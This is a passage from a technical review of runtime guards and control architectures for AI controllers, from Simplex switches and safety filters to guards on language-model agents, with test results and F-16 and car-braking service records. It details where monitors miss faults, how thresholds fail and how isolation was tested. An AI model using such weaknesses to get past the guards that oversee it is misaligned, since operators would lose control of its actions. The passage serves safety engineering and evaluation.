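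Engineers could give the AI a smaller role by adding a speed limit to the safety rule and letting a filter enforce it. But the barrier condition does not determine when to impose or lift that limit, so they would need a separate rule for that. They would also need evidence that the AI is safe enough to keep driving at the lower speed.

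## Experiments with guarded neural networks

The proofs about switching and filtering hold whatever the AI controller does. Experiments help check the proofs' assumptions, such as that the guard always gets its share of the computer's time, and measure how much the guard reduces performance. Researchers often cause failures deliberately, because a well-trained network may fail too rarely to test the guard.

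### A network and its guard on one computer

Engineers at the Sant'Anna school in Pisa tested guards on two physical machines, a pendulum and a small rover. They describe the tests in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, which they released in September 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. In each machine, the neural network, the guard and the backup share one chip. This saves space and power, but a fault in the network's software could disable the guard.

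To prevent this, the engineers use a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that runs directly on the hardware and divides the chip into two virtual computers. One runs the network on Linux. The other runs the guard and the backup, and only it can drive the motors. The hypervisor gives each side its own processor cores and memory. The network receives sensor readings as messages and sends its proposed commands back the same way, so it has no path to the motors that bypasses the guard. (Three of the engineers report holding equity in Accelerat, the company behind the hypervisor.)

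The pendulum is a pole that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller has to keep it upright. The pendulum's state is two angles and two rotation speeds. The AI is a small network with 769 parameters, trained in simulation with random pushes, and the backup is a standard linear controller. The engineers computed an ellipsoid of states from which the backup can rebalance the pole. Every 2 milliseconds, the guard calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the ellipsoid's edge. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and keeps control until it falls below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching between the two controllers. The backup also takes over if the network's command is late.

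In the run the engineers show in detail, someone pushes the pole, the network drives it towards a fall, the backup catches it and the network resumes control. They do not report how many pushes they tried or how often the pole fell without the guard, so the run demonstrates the mechanism but gives no success rate.

Their timing measurements are more thorough. Over 10,000 samples, the network's output took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds to arrive, just inside the 4-millisecond control period. The guard's index calculation and switching logic together took at most 0.0035 milliseconds. A slower network would therefore cause the backup to take over more often, but it would not delay the guard.

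The safety proof requires the guard to predict the next state, but the guard checks only the current one, so a single bad command could in principle push the pole beyond recovery before the guard reacts. The engineers acknowledge this, but skipped the prediction to save computing time and because the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true set of recoverable states. When they varied the model's parameters by 5% and sampled states along the ellipsoid's edge, they found none from which the backup failed. This is good evidence that the edge itself is safe, but it does not show how far past the edge one bad command could take the pole.

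### A rover that slows down before it stops

The rover had to drive along a corridor about 20 metres long, with two turns and a few obstacles. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the rover's network three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to either side. The network then sets the rover's speed and rate of turn. The guard uses the same lidar and defines three zones by distance. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the rover to 1.5 metres per second, and one in the middle zone to 1 metre per second. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person acknowledges the stop.

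In the outer two zones the network still steers, but at a limited speed, so this is not strict permit-or-override control. The speed limit depends only on the distance to the obstacle, so the network regains full speed once the obstacle is far enough away, no matter how badly the network has been driving.

The engineers tried three kinds of trouble:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at about 3 metres per second, its top speed. The zones slowed it down and it stopped without a collision.
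- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The guard ordered a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.
- They doubled the network's commands to imitate an attack. The rover weaved along the straight, probably because the network had never driven so fast, and the guard limited its speed there and in the turns. It reached the end without a safety stop.

They recorded no false alarms or missed detections, but again do not say how many runs they did. The imitation attack was also mild. It used a message that the network's software was designed to accept and did not try to break out of the virtual computer, so it tested the speed limits but not the isolation.

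The side zones show how a safety argument can come to depend on the AI. The corridor was about two metres wide, so side zones as cautious as the front ones would have caused many needless stops. The engineers made the side zones smaller, reasoning that the network's output could never exceed 1 metre per second. A new network with a higher limit would invalidate that reasoning, although a guard is supposed to let developers replace the AI freely. The doubled commands did exceed that limit, and the rover got through, but the full-speed tests had covered only obstacles straight ahead.

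The rover's guard is also harder to verify than the pendulum's. The pendulum's guard runs on a small real-time operating system, while the rover's runs on a reduced version of Linux with a large package of robotics software. The engineers found that this package sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

### A guard that uses the AI's output

A car's guard could avoid many false alarms if it knew where the lanes were. But finding lanes usually takes machine learning, which designers normally forbid a guard to rely on. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out when a guard could rely on machine learning without losing its guarantee. Sha, who developed the original Simplex architecture, is a co-author.

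Their guard finds obstacles with a conventional lidar algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where x is the obstacle's distance and k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres, it is certain to detect an obstacle 0.4 metres high only within 20 metres. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at 17.9 metres per second or less, so the detection range also limits the car's safe speed.

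An earlier design, Perception Simplex, brings the car to a full stop whenever the AI has missed an obstacle that this detector considers critical. It has no information about lanes, so it also stops for objects beside the car's path. Synergistic Simplex adds communication in both directions.

In the design that Bansal and colleagues study, the guard responds to a rejected command by sending the AI the constraint that the command would have broken, such as the position of an obstacle. The AI then gets one more attempt, and the backup brakes only if that also fails the check. Neural Simplex, a 2019 design, already used limited communication of this kind to reduce unnecessary handovers, but only for low-level control. Smolka and Stoller worked on Neural Simplex and later on Black-Box Simplex, which stores a safe plan. Bansal and colleagues prove that the extra attempt is safe if the check never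 passes an unsafe action. If the check sometimes erred, the extra attempt would give a dangerous command a second chance to get through.

In this design, the AI sends the guard the positions of the lanes. The guard brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator without braking for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores those in lanes further away. The proof allows the guard to use the lane positions because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning neither feeds into the other. The guard may not use anything that the AI's obstacle detector relies on, since one error could then make both wrong.

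The guarantee covers only the AI's failure to notice an obstacle. It holds only if everything else works, including the sensors, the brakes and the AI's lane detection. The obstacle must also be stationary or moving away, and the car must stay below the detector's speed limit. The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian walking into the road.

Lane detection and obstacle detection can be independent in this sense and still fail together. Both use the same sensor data, and in the main experiment both were outputs of one neural network. If that network misses a stalled car and also misplaces the lane boundary, the guard may treat the car as being in the next lane and not brake.

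Bansal and colleagues derive formulas for the chance of unsafe behaviour when a lane error and an obstacle error occur together. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone leads to unsafe behaviour, f₂ the chance that an uncaught obstacle error does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error misleads the guard. Under the new design, the chance of unsafe behaviour is f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃. With illustrative values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5, that is 32.5%, compared with 10% under its predecessor, Perception Simplex, and 55% with no guard. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design's guarantee covers double errors. The new design is still less safe than Perception Simplex when they happen.

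They tested the designs in CARLA, a driving simulator, in clear daylight without other traffic. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the network's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. Each design made ten runs in each situation:

| | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Collided every time | 10 of 10 finished, in 10.5 s on average |
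| Perception Simplex | No collisions, none finished | 1 of 10 finished, in 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | No collisions, none finished | 7 of 10 finished, in 15.1 s on average |

None of the guarded cars could finish when the obstacle was in their own lane, because a run ended once emergency braking stopped the car. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the lane information prevented most needless stops, but the car still took about 40% longer than the unguarded one.

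The CARLA network could not accept constraints from the guard, so Bansal and colleagues tested the link that sends them separately, with a different planner in another simulator. The car finished 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. They compare this with the CARLA runs, in which no car got past the obstacle. Because the planner also differed, the comparison does not show how much the link contributed. Nobody has yet tested the two links together.

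### Safe driving on a failed trip

The two-level guard in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* is meant to catch commands that are safe to carry out but would make the trip fail. The researchers tested it in a simple motorway simulator by inserting faulty commands that skipped a required checkpoint, led into a restricted zone or wasted too much of the fuel budget. The guard predicts a few steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would become unsafe or the trip could no longer succeed. A backup then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

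Each type of guard faced the same 108 trips:

| Guard | Trips completed | Interventions per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0 |
| Simplex guard that checks driving safety | 44% | 1.4 |
| Guard that checks the trip's rules without predicting | 44% | 30.3 |
| Guard that predicts both safety and the trip's success | 73% | 5.4 |

The car completed more trips with fewer interventions when the guard predicted further ahead. It completed 52% of trips with about 17 interventions each when the guard predicted one step ahead, and 72% with about 5 each when it predicted four. The longer prediction let the guard reject bad commands while the car could still complete the trip.

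Looking ahead also caused some false alarms. On trips without inserted faults, the four-step guard rejected 8% of acceptable commands, the six-step guard 11% and the eight-step guard 2%. This uneven pattern may be due to chance, since the completion rates reported for these trips are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few runs.

The planner in the main test followed hand-written rules. In a smaller test of 36 trips per design, a neural network trained for ordinary motorway driving chose the manoeuvres instead. The network completed 28% of trips without a guard, 25% with a guard that checked only driving safety, and 75% with the predictive guard, which intervened about seven times per trip. Its poor result without a guard is unsurprising because it had not been trained for these missions. The rule-based planner also completed 75% of trips with the predictive guard.

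Most of the remaining failures came from the backup. The researchers examined 30 failed trips with the predictive guard, and the backup had taken over in all of them. In 24, the car still broke a driving-safety limit, and 21 involved dense traffic. The guard had noticed the problem late or not at all in only 9. A verified backup is supposed to keep the car within safety limits after it takes over, but slowing the car in its lane was often not enough.

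### The price of intervening, and ways to do it less

The drawbacks of a guard depend partly on its type. Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, compared two switches and two filters. One switch and one filter used a safe set worked out in advance, and the other two guards simulated the backup during operation. A conventional controller, not a neural network, steered a simulated spacecraft towards another from almost 10 kilometres away. The approaching spacecraft had to obey a speed limit that tightened as it got closer. The simulated backup led into a parking orbit that needed no fuel.

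All four guards kept the spacecraft within its limits in the single run shown for each. Averaged over 100 simulations, computing times differed widely:

| | Safe set worked out in advance | Backup simulated during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1 | 11.3 |
| Filter | 3.25 | 13.3 |

Times are multiples of the fastest guard's time. The switch that simulated its backup also chattered, meaning it switched rapidly back and forth between controllers. The same group then studied guards around a docking controller that was still learning. By 2024, Singletary and colleagues had flown a related method, blending, on the X-62.

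In *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, Shi, He and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce unnecessary interventions by guards on neural networks. They used eight simulated systems, including pendulums, a quadcopter and a line of four cars. Their guard calculates the command a verified linear backup would give and replaces the network's command if the two differ by more than a threshold. For the quadcopter, the backup's command is −0.48η − 1.29ω, where η is the angle and ω the speed of rotation, and the threshold is 0.59. At an angle of 0.5 and a speed of 0.2, the backup would command about −0.50, so the guard would pass a command of −0.1 but replace one of +0.3.

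Without a guard, the networks broke their safety rules in 7 to 182 of every 1,000 runs, depending on the system, and in 79 on average. The new guard and an older one both prevented every violation, but the new guard intervened 313 times per 1,000 runs on average, compared with 473 for the older one.

Although the guard intervened less than once per run on average, the guarded networks lost almost nine-tenths of their speed advantage over the backup. The networks alone took an average of 13.3 steps to settle into a steady state, the backup alone took 25.1, and the guarded networks took 23.6.

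The absence of violations was observed in experiments but not proved. Shi and colleagues verified the backup, but they chose the threshold by searching for one that worked well in simulation. When they picked thresholds at random, violations rose to 117 per 1,000 runs, more than with no guard. More recent work has tried other ways to intervene less. Kim and colleagues analysed guards that follow the AI's plan further ahead, and Jäger and colleagues gave the guard a second backup.

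Another option is to train the switch. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network to choose between two hand-designed controllers, rewarding it for using the untrusted one and penalising it for safety violations. They compared it with a guard that calculates every state the vehicle might reach. For an aircraft following a leader among obstacles, the learned switch used the untrusted controller 89% of the time, while the guard used it 48% of the time. In two of the five scenarios, however, the learned switch used it less than the guard did.

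Neither guard allowed a violation in 100 randomised trials per scenario. But a learned switch brings back the problem that guards are meant to solve. Miller and colleagues prove that an optimal switch is safe under certain conditions, but ordinary training does not guarantee an optimal one. They selected their switches from the trained networks that had behaved safely in tests.

### From trial counts to failure rates

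If a guard prevents every violation in n independent runs, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, or slightly less when n is small. Ten runs in CARLA without a collision therefore rule out only rates above 26%, and the 100 trials of the learned switch rule out rates above 3%. Shi and colleagues repeated their 1,000 runs ten times for each system, which gives a limit of about 3 in 10,000 runs, still far above the one-in-a-billion rates required in aviation.

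These limits apply only to conditions like those in the tests. The ten CARLA runs repeated one kind of fault on nearly the same road, so another thousand such runs would reveal little about rain or a fallen motorcycle. Inserting faults can measure how reliably the guard stops a particular bad command, but not how often the AI would give that command or what other bad commands it would give.

Most of these guards also had unusually good information. Sensors on the pendulum measure its angles directly, and the guard on the simulated spacecraft received the craft's exact position and speed. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, the networks received between two and seven numbers, and the model used to design the guard matched the simulator almost perfectly. The rover and the CARLA car had to find obstacles with lidar, but the rover drove only in a laboratory corridor and the car only on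 a clear, empty road. Neither test included a case where the network made its own perception errors in conditions that also made the obstacle hard for the guard to detect.

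## Guards for language models that plan or issue commands

A language model that controls a machine usually reads a goal in words and proposes a step, such as "grasp the red box", "restart the pump" or "install the new configuration". Conventional software then turns the step into movements, valve positions or file changes. Engineers can also put a guard between the model and this software, but they may have no equation that predicts what the step will do, no agreed set of safe states, and no backup action that is harmless in every situation.

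### Checking a speed and checking an instruction

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Barak Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot told to "move to the target pallet". Its AI proposes a speed of 1.2 metres per second. At that speed, the robot would travel 0.30 metres during its 0.25-second reaction time and another 0.45 metres while braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. With a required margin of 0.20 metres, it needs 0.95 metres of clear floor. If something blocks the sensors' view and only 0.8 metres are reliably clear, the guard must not allow that speed. The highest speed it could allow is about 1.04 metres per second.

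A guard has no formula for checking whether the command "restart the pump" is safe. The answer depends on why the pump stopped, whether the valves are in the right position and whether a technician is working on the machinery. The guard can find some of this information in sensor data and some in maintenance records or operating procedures, but nobody wrote down the rest. A safety filter doesn't help either, because it selects the closest allowed command, and "restart the pump" has no slightly milder version.

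Checking the wording of an instruction is not enough. In the warehouse, a guard that looks for harmful requests passes the instruction because fetching a pallet is harmless. The motor controller accepts the speed because an outdated map shows a clear aisle. Both checks work as designed, but the robot can still hit the obstruction because no component checked whether the map was recent enough to rely on. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that checks at a single level can't make language-model agents safe. It is a position paper and the warehouse case is an illustration, so neither shows how often such failures happen.

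### When refusing is dangerous

When a guard blocks a chatbot's answer, the user goes without it, but a machine can keep moving, heating up or filling after a guard blocks a command. For example, if a reactor is losing its cooling, leaving the pump off may be the most dangerous choice available.

Guards for machines therefore need to do more than block actions. Or's list has five responses: authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or ask a person. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a guard to replace a language model's risky actions with safe ones. They report that it steered models away from collisions in simulated driving and from bankruptcy in simulated online trade, without making them worse at their tasks. As with the learned switches described earlier, good test results don't prove that such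 a guard is safe.

### Judging advice to an industrial plant

A model can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose a way to test for this. The model receives a plant's state, alarms, procedures and its own level of authority. Its answer becomes a structured record of the proposed action, the evidence for it, the checks already made and the way to undo it. Fixed rules and plant simulations then put the record through five gates, with no language model as judge. The pump failures in this table are illustrations:

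| Gate | What it checks | How "restart the pump" could fail |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | It names a pump that the plant does not have |
| T1 | The evidence is current and trustworthy | It relies on a flow meter marked as faulty |
| T2 | The proposal addresses the hazard | It ignores the leak that made the pump stop |
| T3 | Authority and procedure allow the action | The model may only advise, not operate equipment |
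| T4 | The physical consequences are acceptable | The reactor overheats before the flow recovers |

A proposal that fails any gate gets no score. Those that pass get a weighted score, in which physical consequences count for 30%, admissibility and usefulness for 20% each, and evidence and hazard understanding for 15% each. Without the gates, a proposal with no admissibility points could still score 0.8 out of 1.

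The framework counts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. One test case, for a distillation column, requires the model to pass the decision to someone else. The framework has three levels of authority: the model may only advise, may propose limited actions for a person to approve, or may propose actions within a fixed operating range. The model's authority can shrink during an episode, but it can't grow on the basis of model output claiming that more is needed.

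Engineers can sometimes calculate the outcome of an instruction, as the last gate, T4, shows. With a good simulation of the reactor, they can predict how restarting a pump will affect its temperature. The other gates depend on people writing down the plant's rules correctly, and a missing rule would let a dangerous proposal through.

ADMITBench tests models before use and does not act as a guard in a running plant. Its first release, from August 2026, covers a stirred-tank reactor and a distillation column. Misra and colleagues report no results for any language model, so the benchmark does not yet show how often models give inadmissible advice.

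### A simulated robot with several layers of checks

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a guard, but only in simulation. The robot, an arm on a mobile base, has six skills, such as grasping and navigation, and the AI can act only by requesting one of them. The guard first checks whether the current setting permits the skill, then whether the details of the request follow the rules. While the robot acts, a monitor checks for problems, and a recovery manager can retry the action, undo it or call a person.

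Each design went through 1,000 trials. In half, the robot requested something unauthorised, such as entering a forbidden zone. In the rest, something went wrong during an authorised action, such as the arm using too much force or a person coming close.

| Design | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during action | Failures recovered from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0% | 0% | 33% |
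| Fixed rules checked before the action | 60% | 0% | 46% |
| Safety checks built into each skill | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| Two designs modelled on published robot guards, which check only before the action | 96% | 0% | 32% and 38% |
| Full guard | 96% | 61% | 91% |

The zeros in the third column follow from the designs, because a check before the action can't detect a person who walks up to the robot afterwards. The 61% mostly reflects the detection probabilities that Qin and colleagues chose. Their simulated watcher had no sensors to interpret, and it detected each violation with a preset probability of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the setting. These probabilities average 0.6.

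The most worrying figure is that the watcher noticed people coming close only 25% of the time. This is mainly because it looked for people only in the setting meant for shared workspaces, which made up about a quarter of the trials. With a detection probability of 0.9 in those trials, the expected overall rate is about 23%. The practical risk is that someone selects the wrong setting and the robot then ignores people entirely.

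The trials also don't show how well the guard would handle a language model's mistakes, because the simulation drew the requests at random. The guard never blocked an authorised request, but Qin and colleagues attribute this to the unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. They give no false-alarm rate for the watcher. They cite a finding that RoboGuard, a two-stage guard for robots controlled by language models, cut the execution of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%.

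Undoing an action worked only 53% of the time, partly because some skills had no way to reverse what they did. If the guard crashes, the robot halts. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that halting could cause a failure when time is short.

### Should permission come in degrees?

Designers disagree about whether a guard should be able to give a language model partial permission. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make every authorisation a yes-or-no decision about one fully specified action. A yes allows the system to issue an execution grant, a permission that works once and only for that exact action. The system checks the conditions again when the AI uses the grant. If required evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory, the answer is no.

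A system built this way can still have a reduced mode, but its designers have to specify separately which actions that mode allows and how the system enters and leaves it. For the pump, they might define a mode in which the AI can read gauges and request an inspection but can't start equipment. The guard would still either permit or refuse each request in that mode.

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) instead lets the guard reduce the AI's authority. The IBM framework can slow the AI's use of a tool, pause the AI, cut it off from sensitive resources or shut it down permanently. It can also let the AI continue in a read-only or search-only mode after unsafe behaviour. In the paper's example, a hospital assistant that tries to open the records of patients outside a clinician's care loses the ability to make new queries but can still summarise records it is authorised to see.

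*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes "runtime assurance contracts", which specify how an AI's authority changes with the evidence. The AI may act only if every mandatory check passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. When a check fails, the system retries, switches to another component, asks a person, waits in a safe state or stops, depending on the check. For example, an AI preparing a prescription from an outdated medication list must first refresh the list and then get a clinician's approval. The approval lapses if the list or the prescription changes before the AI acts.

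The system can ask a person only if someone qualified can answer before the deadline. Otherwise it must wait or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval. Zabolotnii notes that waiting or stopping can also do harm, for example by delaying care or shutting down a service.

These positions overlap. The contract's final permission to act is also yes or no, and Wu and colleagues' scheme could express a read-only mode as a set of permitted actions. They differ more in how they treat changes to a request. Qin and colleagues' guard can reduce the force and speed of a grasp and then let it proceed. Under the execution-grant scheme, any change that affects the outcome creates a new action, which needs its own decision.

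The stricter rule has a good physical justification, because a gentler version of an action is not always safer. A robot that crosses a conveyor belt at half speed, for example, is in the way for twice as long. The extra decision takes time, but engineers could skip it for changes they have already shown to be safe.

### What has been tested

Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested execution grants only on financial transfers. All 34 test decisions and 15 further checks gave the specified results. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant at once, and exactly one succeeded. This is good evidence that the single-use rule works in their program, but little evidence of whether the rules would permit the right physical actions. Khan and colleagues describe a plan to test AGENTSAFE in 50 to 100 scenarios but report no results.

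Zabolotnii tested contracts on software tasks, while the medical and industrial cases are illustrations. The main test compared two ways of combining warning signs when an AI proposes to change a file. The contract blocks the change if any sign appears. The alternative adds up the weights of the signs that appear and blocks the change if the total reaches a threshold. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and a threshold of 0.6, taken from a software vendor's example, no single sign can block the change.

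The weighted score let through 80 of 87 faulty changes. The contract let through 7 at first, and none after Zabolotnii improved its detectors using the same cases. But when the threshold was lowered to 0.25 or less, the score made the same decisions as the contract. Zabolotnii proves that, when each sign is either present or absent and sometimes appears alone, the score and the contract agree on every case only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

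An AI model from another company wrote a second, much harder set of cases without seeing the guard. The contract let through 35 of the set's 79 faulty changes, but some of these were harmless placeholder passwords or problems the detectors were never meant to find. Without these and two errors in the test setup, the contract missed 16 of 62, or 26%. The best-tuned weighted score missed the same cases, because neither rule can respond to a sign that no detector picks up.

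Another test covered 72 attempted actions in software approval, including requests for human review. The contract matched the labels from two AI judges every time, and so did a conventional program with the same capabilities. None of the attempts tested a case where the system had to wait for an unavailable reviewer, which could easily happen in a plant at night.

These tests mostly checked whether software followed its own rules. None measured whether an AI is safe enough to keep operating a physical machine with reduced authority.

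### Blocking actions by their estimated harm

A guard could also estimate the probability that an action will cause harm and block the action if that probability exceeds a limit. Nobody then has to write down a safe set, but the guard needs a reliable way to predict harm.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues studied such guards in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). The guard uses many theories of how the world works and gives more weight to those that fit past observations. Averaging their predictions may hide a danger that only one plausible theory predicts, so a more cautious version uses the highest probability of harm given by any sufficiently plausible theory.

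These guards were tested in a toy problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, some of which can kill it. Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging guard prevented all deaths when the limit was low, but the agent often died when the limit was higher. Even a guard that knew the true probabilities allowed many deaths at a limit of 0.1, since an agent that takes ten actions with a 10% risk each has a 65% chance of dying. To keep the total risk of 1,000 actions below 1%, the limit would have to be about one in 100,000 per action.

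When the cautious version counted too few theories as plausible, it usually underestimated the danger of actions that were harmful half the time. The researchers could measure this because they had designed the toy world and knew its true probabilities. In a real plant, the guard would be reliable only if its theories included the failure that was about to happen.

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, with £59 million from the government research agency ARIA, set out to develop guards of this kind on a much larger scale. It aimed to combine scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper" AI that limits the risks of other AI agents (ARIA, 2025). Planned uses included energy networks and clinical trials.

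The programme has since moved away from this goal. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million project to develop the machine learning that the gatekeeper needed. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of these abilities anyway. The programme redirected the money to tools for mathematical modelling and verification. In the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely.

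ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now focuses first on cybersecurity. Its funding page invites teams to build security software with computer-checked proofs, and a separate team then attacks that software. The revised plan still mentions, as a possible later application, a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup, which is essentially the Simplex architecture.

The plan also suggests limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which could help when no action is harmless. If restarting the pump carries a 1% risk of an accident and leaving it off carries a 5% risk, the guard should allow the restart. The guard would need reliable estimates of both risks in time for the restart to help.

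## What guards have done in service

Guards have been overriding pilots and drivers for years. Two with long public records are the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) and automatic emergency braking in cars. Both were built to guard human operators, and Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning (Hobbs and Li, 2023, *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*).

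### The F-16's recovery manoeuvre

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another jet called three times for the student to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, a distance it would have fallen in about three seconds at the dive's average rate.

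The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the system flew a recovery, and compares that path with a stored map of terrain heights plus a safety buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g until the aircraft is on course to clear the terrain.

The F-16's system has only this one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and it takes little computing power. Pilots also recognised it from their training, which improved their opinion of the system. A related system for avoiding other aircraft chooses from nine manoeuvres, and designs for small drones and cargo planes may use three or more. A less agile aircraft may need more than one option because it cannot always climb over a ridge that an F-16 could clear.

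Auto GCAS also does not have to find the obstacle, which is the hardest problem for a car's guard. The ground does not move, and the system looks up the ground's height on a map instead of interpreting a camera image. But it still needs the aircraft's correct position and orientation. If the navigation system got these wrong, the recovery maneuver could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hardware and software checks are meant to catch such failures, and Auto GCAS does not intervene if a subsystem it needs has failed.

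### How late is late enough

Hobbs and colleagues report that putting doing no harm and not interfering ahead of preventing collisions was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. To avoid harm, the pilot can interrupt a recovery or start one manually. To avoid interference, the pilot can choose the level of protection or turn the system off.

Engineers needed a numerical limit to test whether an automatic recovery met the "do not interfere" rule. They used a measure called time available, which is zero if a recovery starting now would just scrape the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and pulled up when they felt they had to. After each run they rated the timing and their own anxiety. The researchers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less than 1.5 seconds available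 counts as nuisance-free, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

The system therefore has to act in the last 1.5 seconds before a crash becomes unavoidable. Acting earlier annoys the pilot. An aircraft losing 900 feet a second falls about 1,350 feet in that time, and this margin also has to cover errors in the terrain map and in the aircraft's position.

Some missions need the guard to intervene even later. The normal setting, "norm", has buffers large enough for most flying. A second setting, "min", shrinks the buffers so that pilots can fly very low without needless recoveries, but it gives less protection.

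Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust in the system, as did symbols on the pilot's display showing what it was doing and the knowledge that it was 98% reliable. Trust mattered because a single false pull-up might have led pilots to switch the system off. When the system moved to the F-35, testers again looked for false alarms. In June 2019, a test pilot flew an F-35C low over West Virginia partly to confirm that the software gave no false warnings near the ground.

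### Counting the saves

Auto GCAS entered the F-16 fleet in autumn 2014, and by 2016 more than 600 of the jets had it. By June 2023, it had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory article *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance* (Castrejon, 2023).

Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system. This is easy in the Arizona case, because the pilot was unconscious and seconds from the ground, but harder if a pilot was awake and might have pulled up a moment later. People make the same kind of judgement about crashes of aircraft without the system. Air Force Reserve Command quotes Chris Keithley, a test squadron's commander, who believed that Auto GCAS could have saved two people killed when an F-16 flew into the ground in 2001.

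The official tally counts saves but not F-16s that hit the ground with the system fitted and switched on, so it does not give a success rate. Even if there were no such crashes, 12 successes in 12 emergencies would rule out only failure rates above 22%, at 95% confidence. The tally also leaves out false pull-ups, which the Air Force should be able to count because the system is required to record data on every activation.

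The test programme provides stronger statistical evidence. By autumn 2010, testers had recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. If those trials were independent, they rule out a failure rate above about one in 560 under the same conditions. The test pilots were flying at the ground on purpose, though. There have been far fewer saves in service, but they include the emergencies the system was built for.

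AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such accidents. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Checking this projection would require the number of losses among aircraft fitted with the system.

### Aircraft flown by AI

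The Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California tests new flight-control algorithms on two aircraft, a Learjet and the X-62A, a modified F-16. Singletary and colleagues tested their blending method on the X-62A. Both aircraft carry a guard. Kerianne Hobbs explained to Castrejon that engineers set limits tighter than the aircraft's own, such as a top speed below its maximum. The AI may fly anywhere within these tighter limits. If it leaves them, the guard hands control to a human pilot, who recovers the aircraft.

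This is permit-or-override control with a person as the backup. No proof guarantees how a pilot will react, so the AI's limits must be far enough inside the real ones to give the pilot time to respond. Suppose the AI's lowest permitted altitude is 2,000 feet above the real minimum. If the aircraft drops below the AI's limit at 200 feet a second, the pilot has ten seconds to notice, take over and level out, or less if the descent steepens.

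The arrangement also needs a trained pilot on board, so it suits a test programme better than an aircraft meant to fly without one. Hobbs hoped to add a boundary on the map that the AI could not cross, and said combining several such protections was one of the biggest challenges.

Castrejon does not report how often these limits stopped an AI or how often a safety pilot stepped in. Such a count would be the most direct service evidence about guards around AI, but with limits this tight, many of the handovers could come from an AI that had strayed slightly in clear air, with no accident likely. The blending flights of September 2024 do not provide this evidence, because a human pilot took the AI's place in them.

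### Emergency braking in millions of cars

Automatic emergency braking has a much larger record. The biggest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states.

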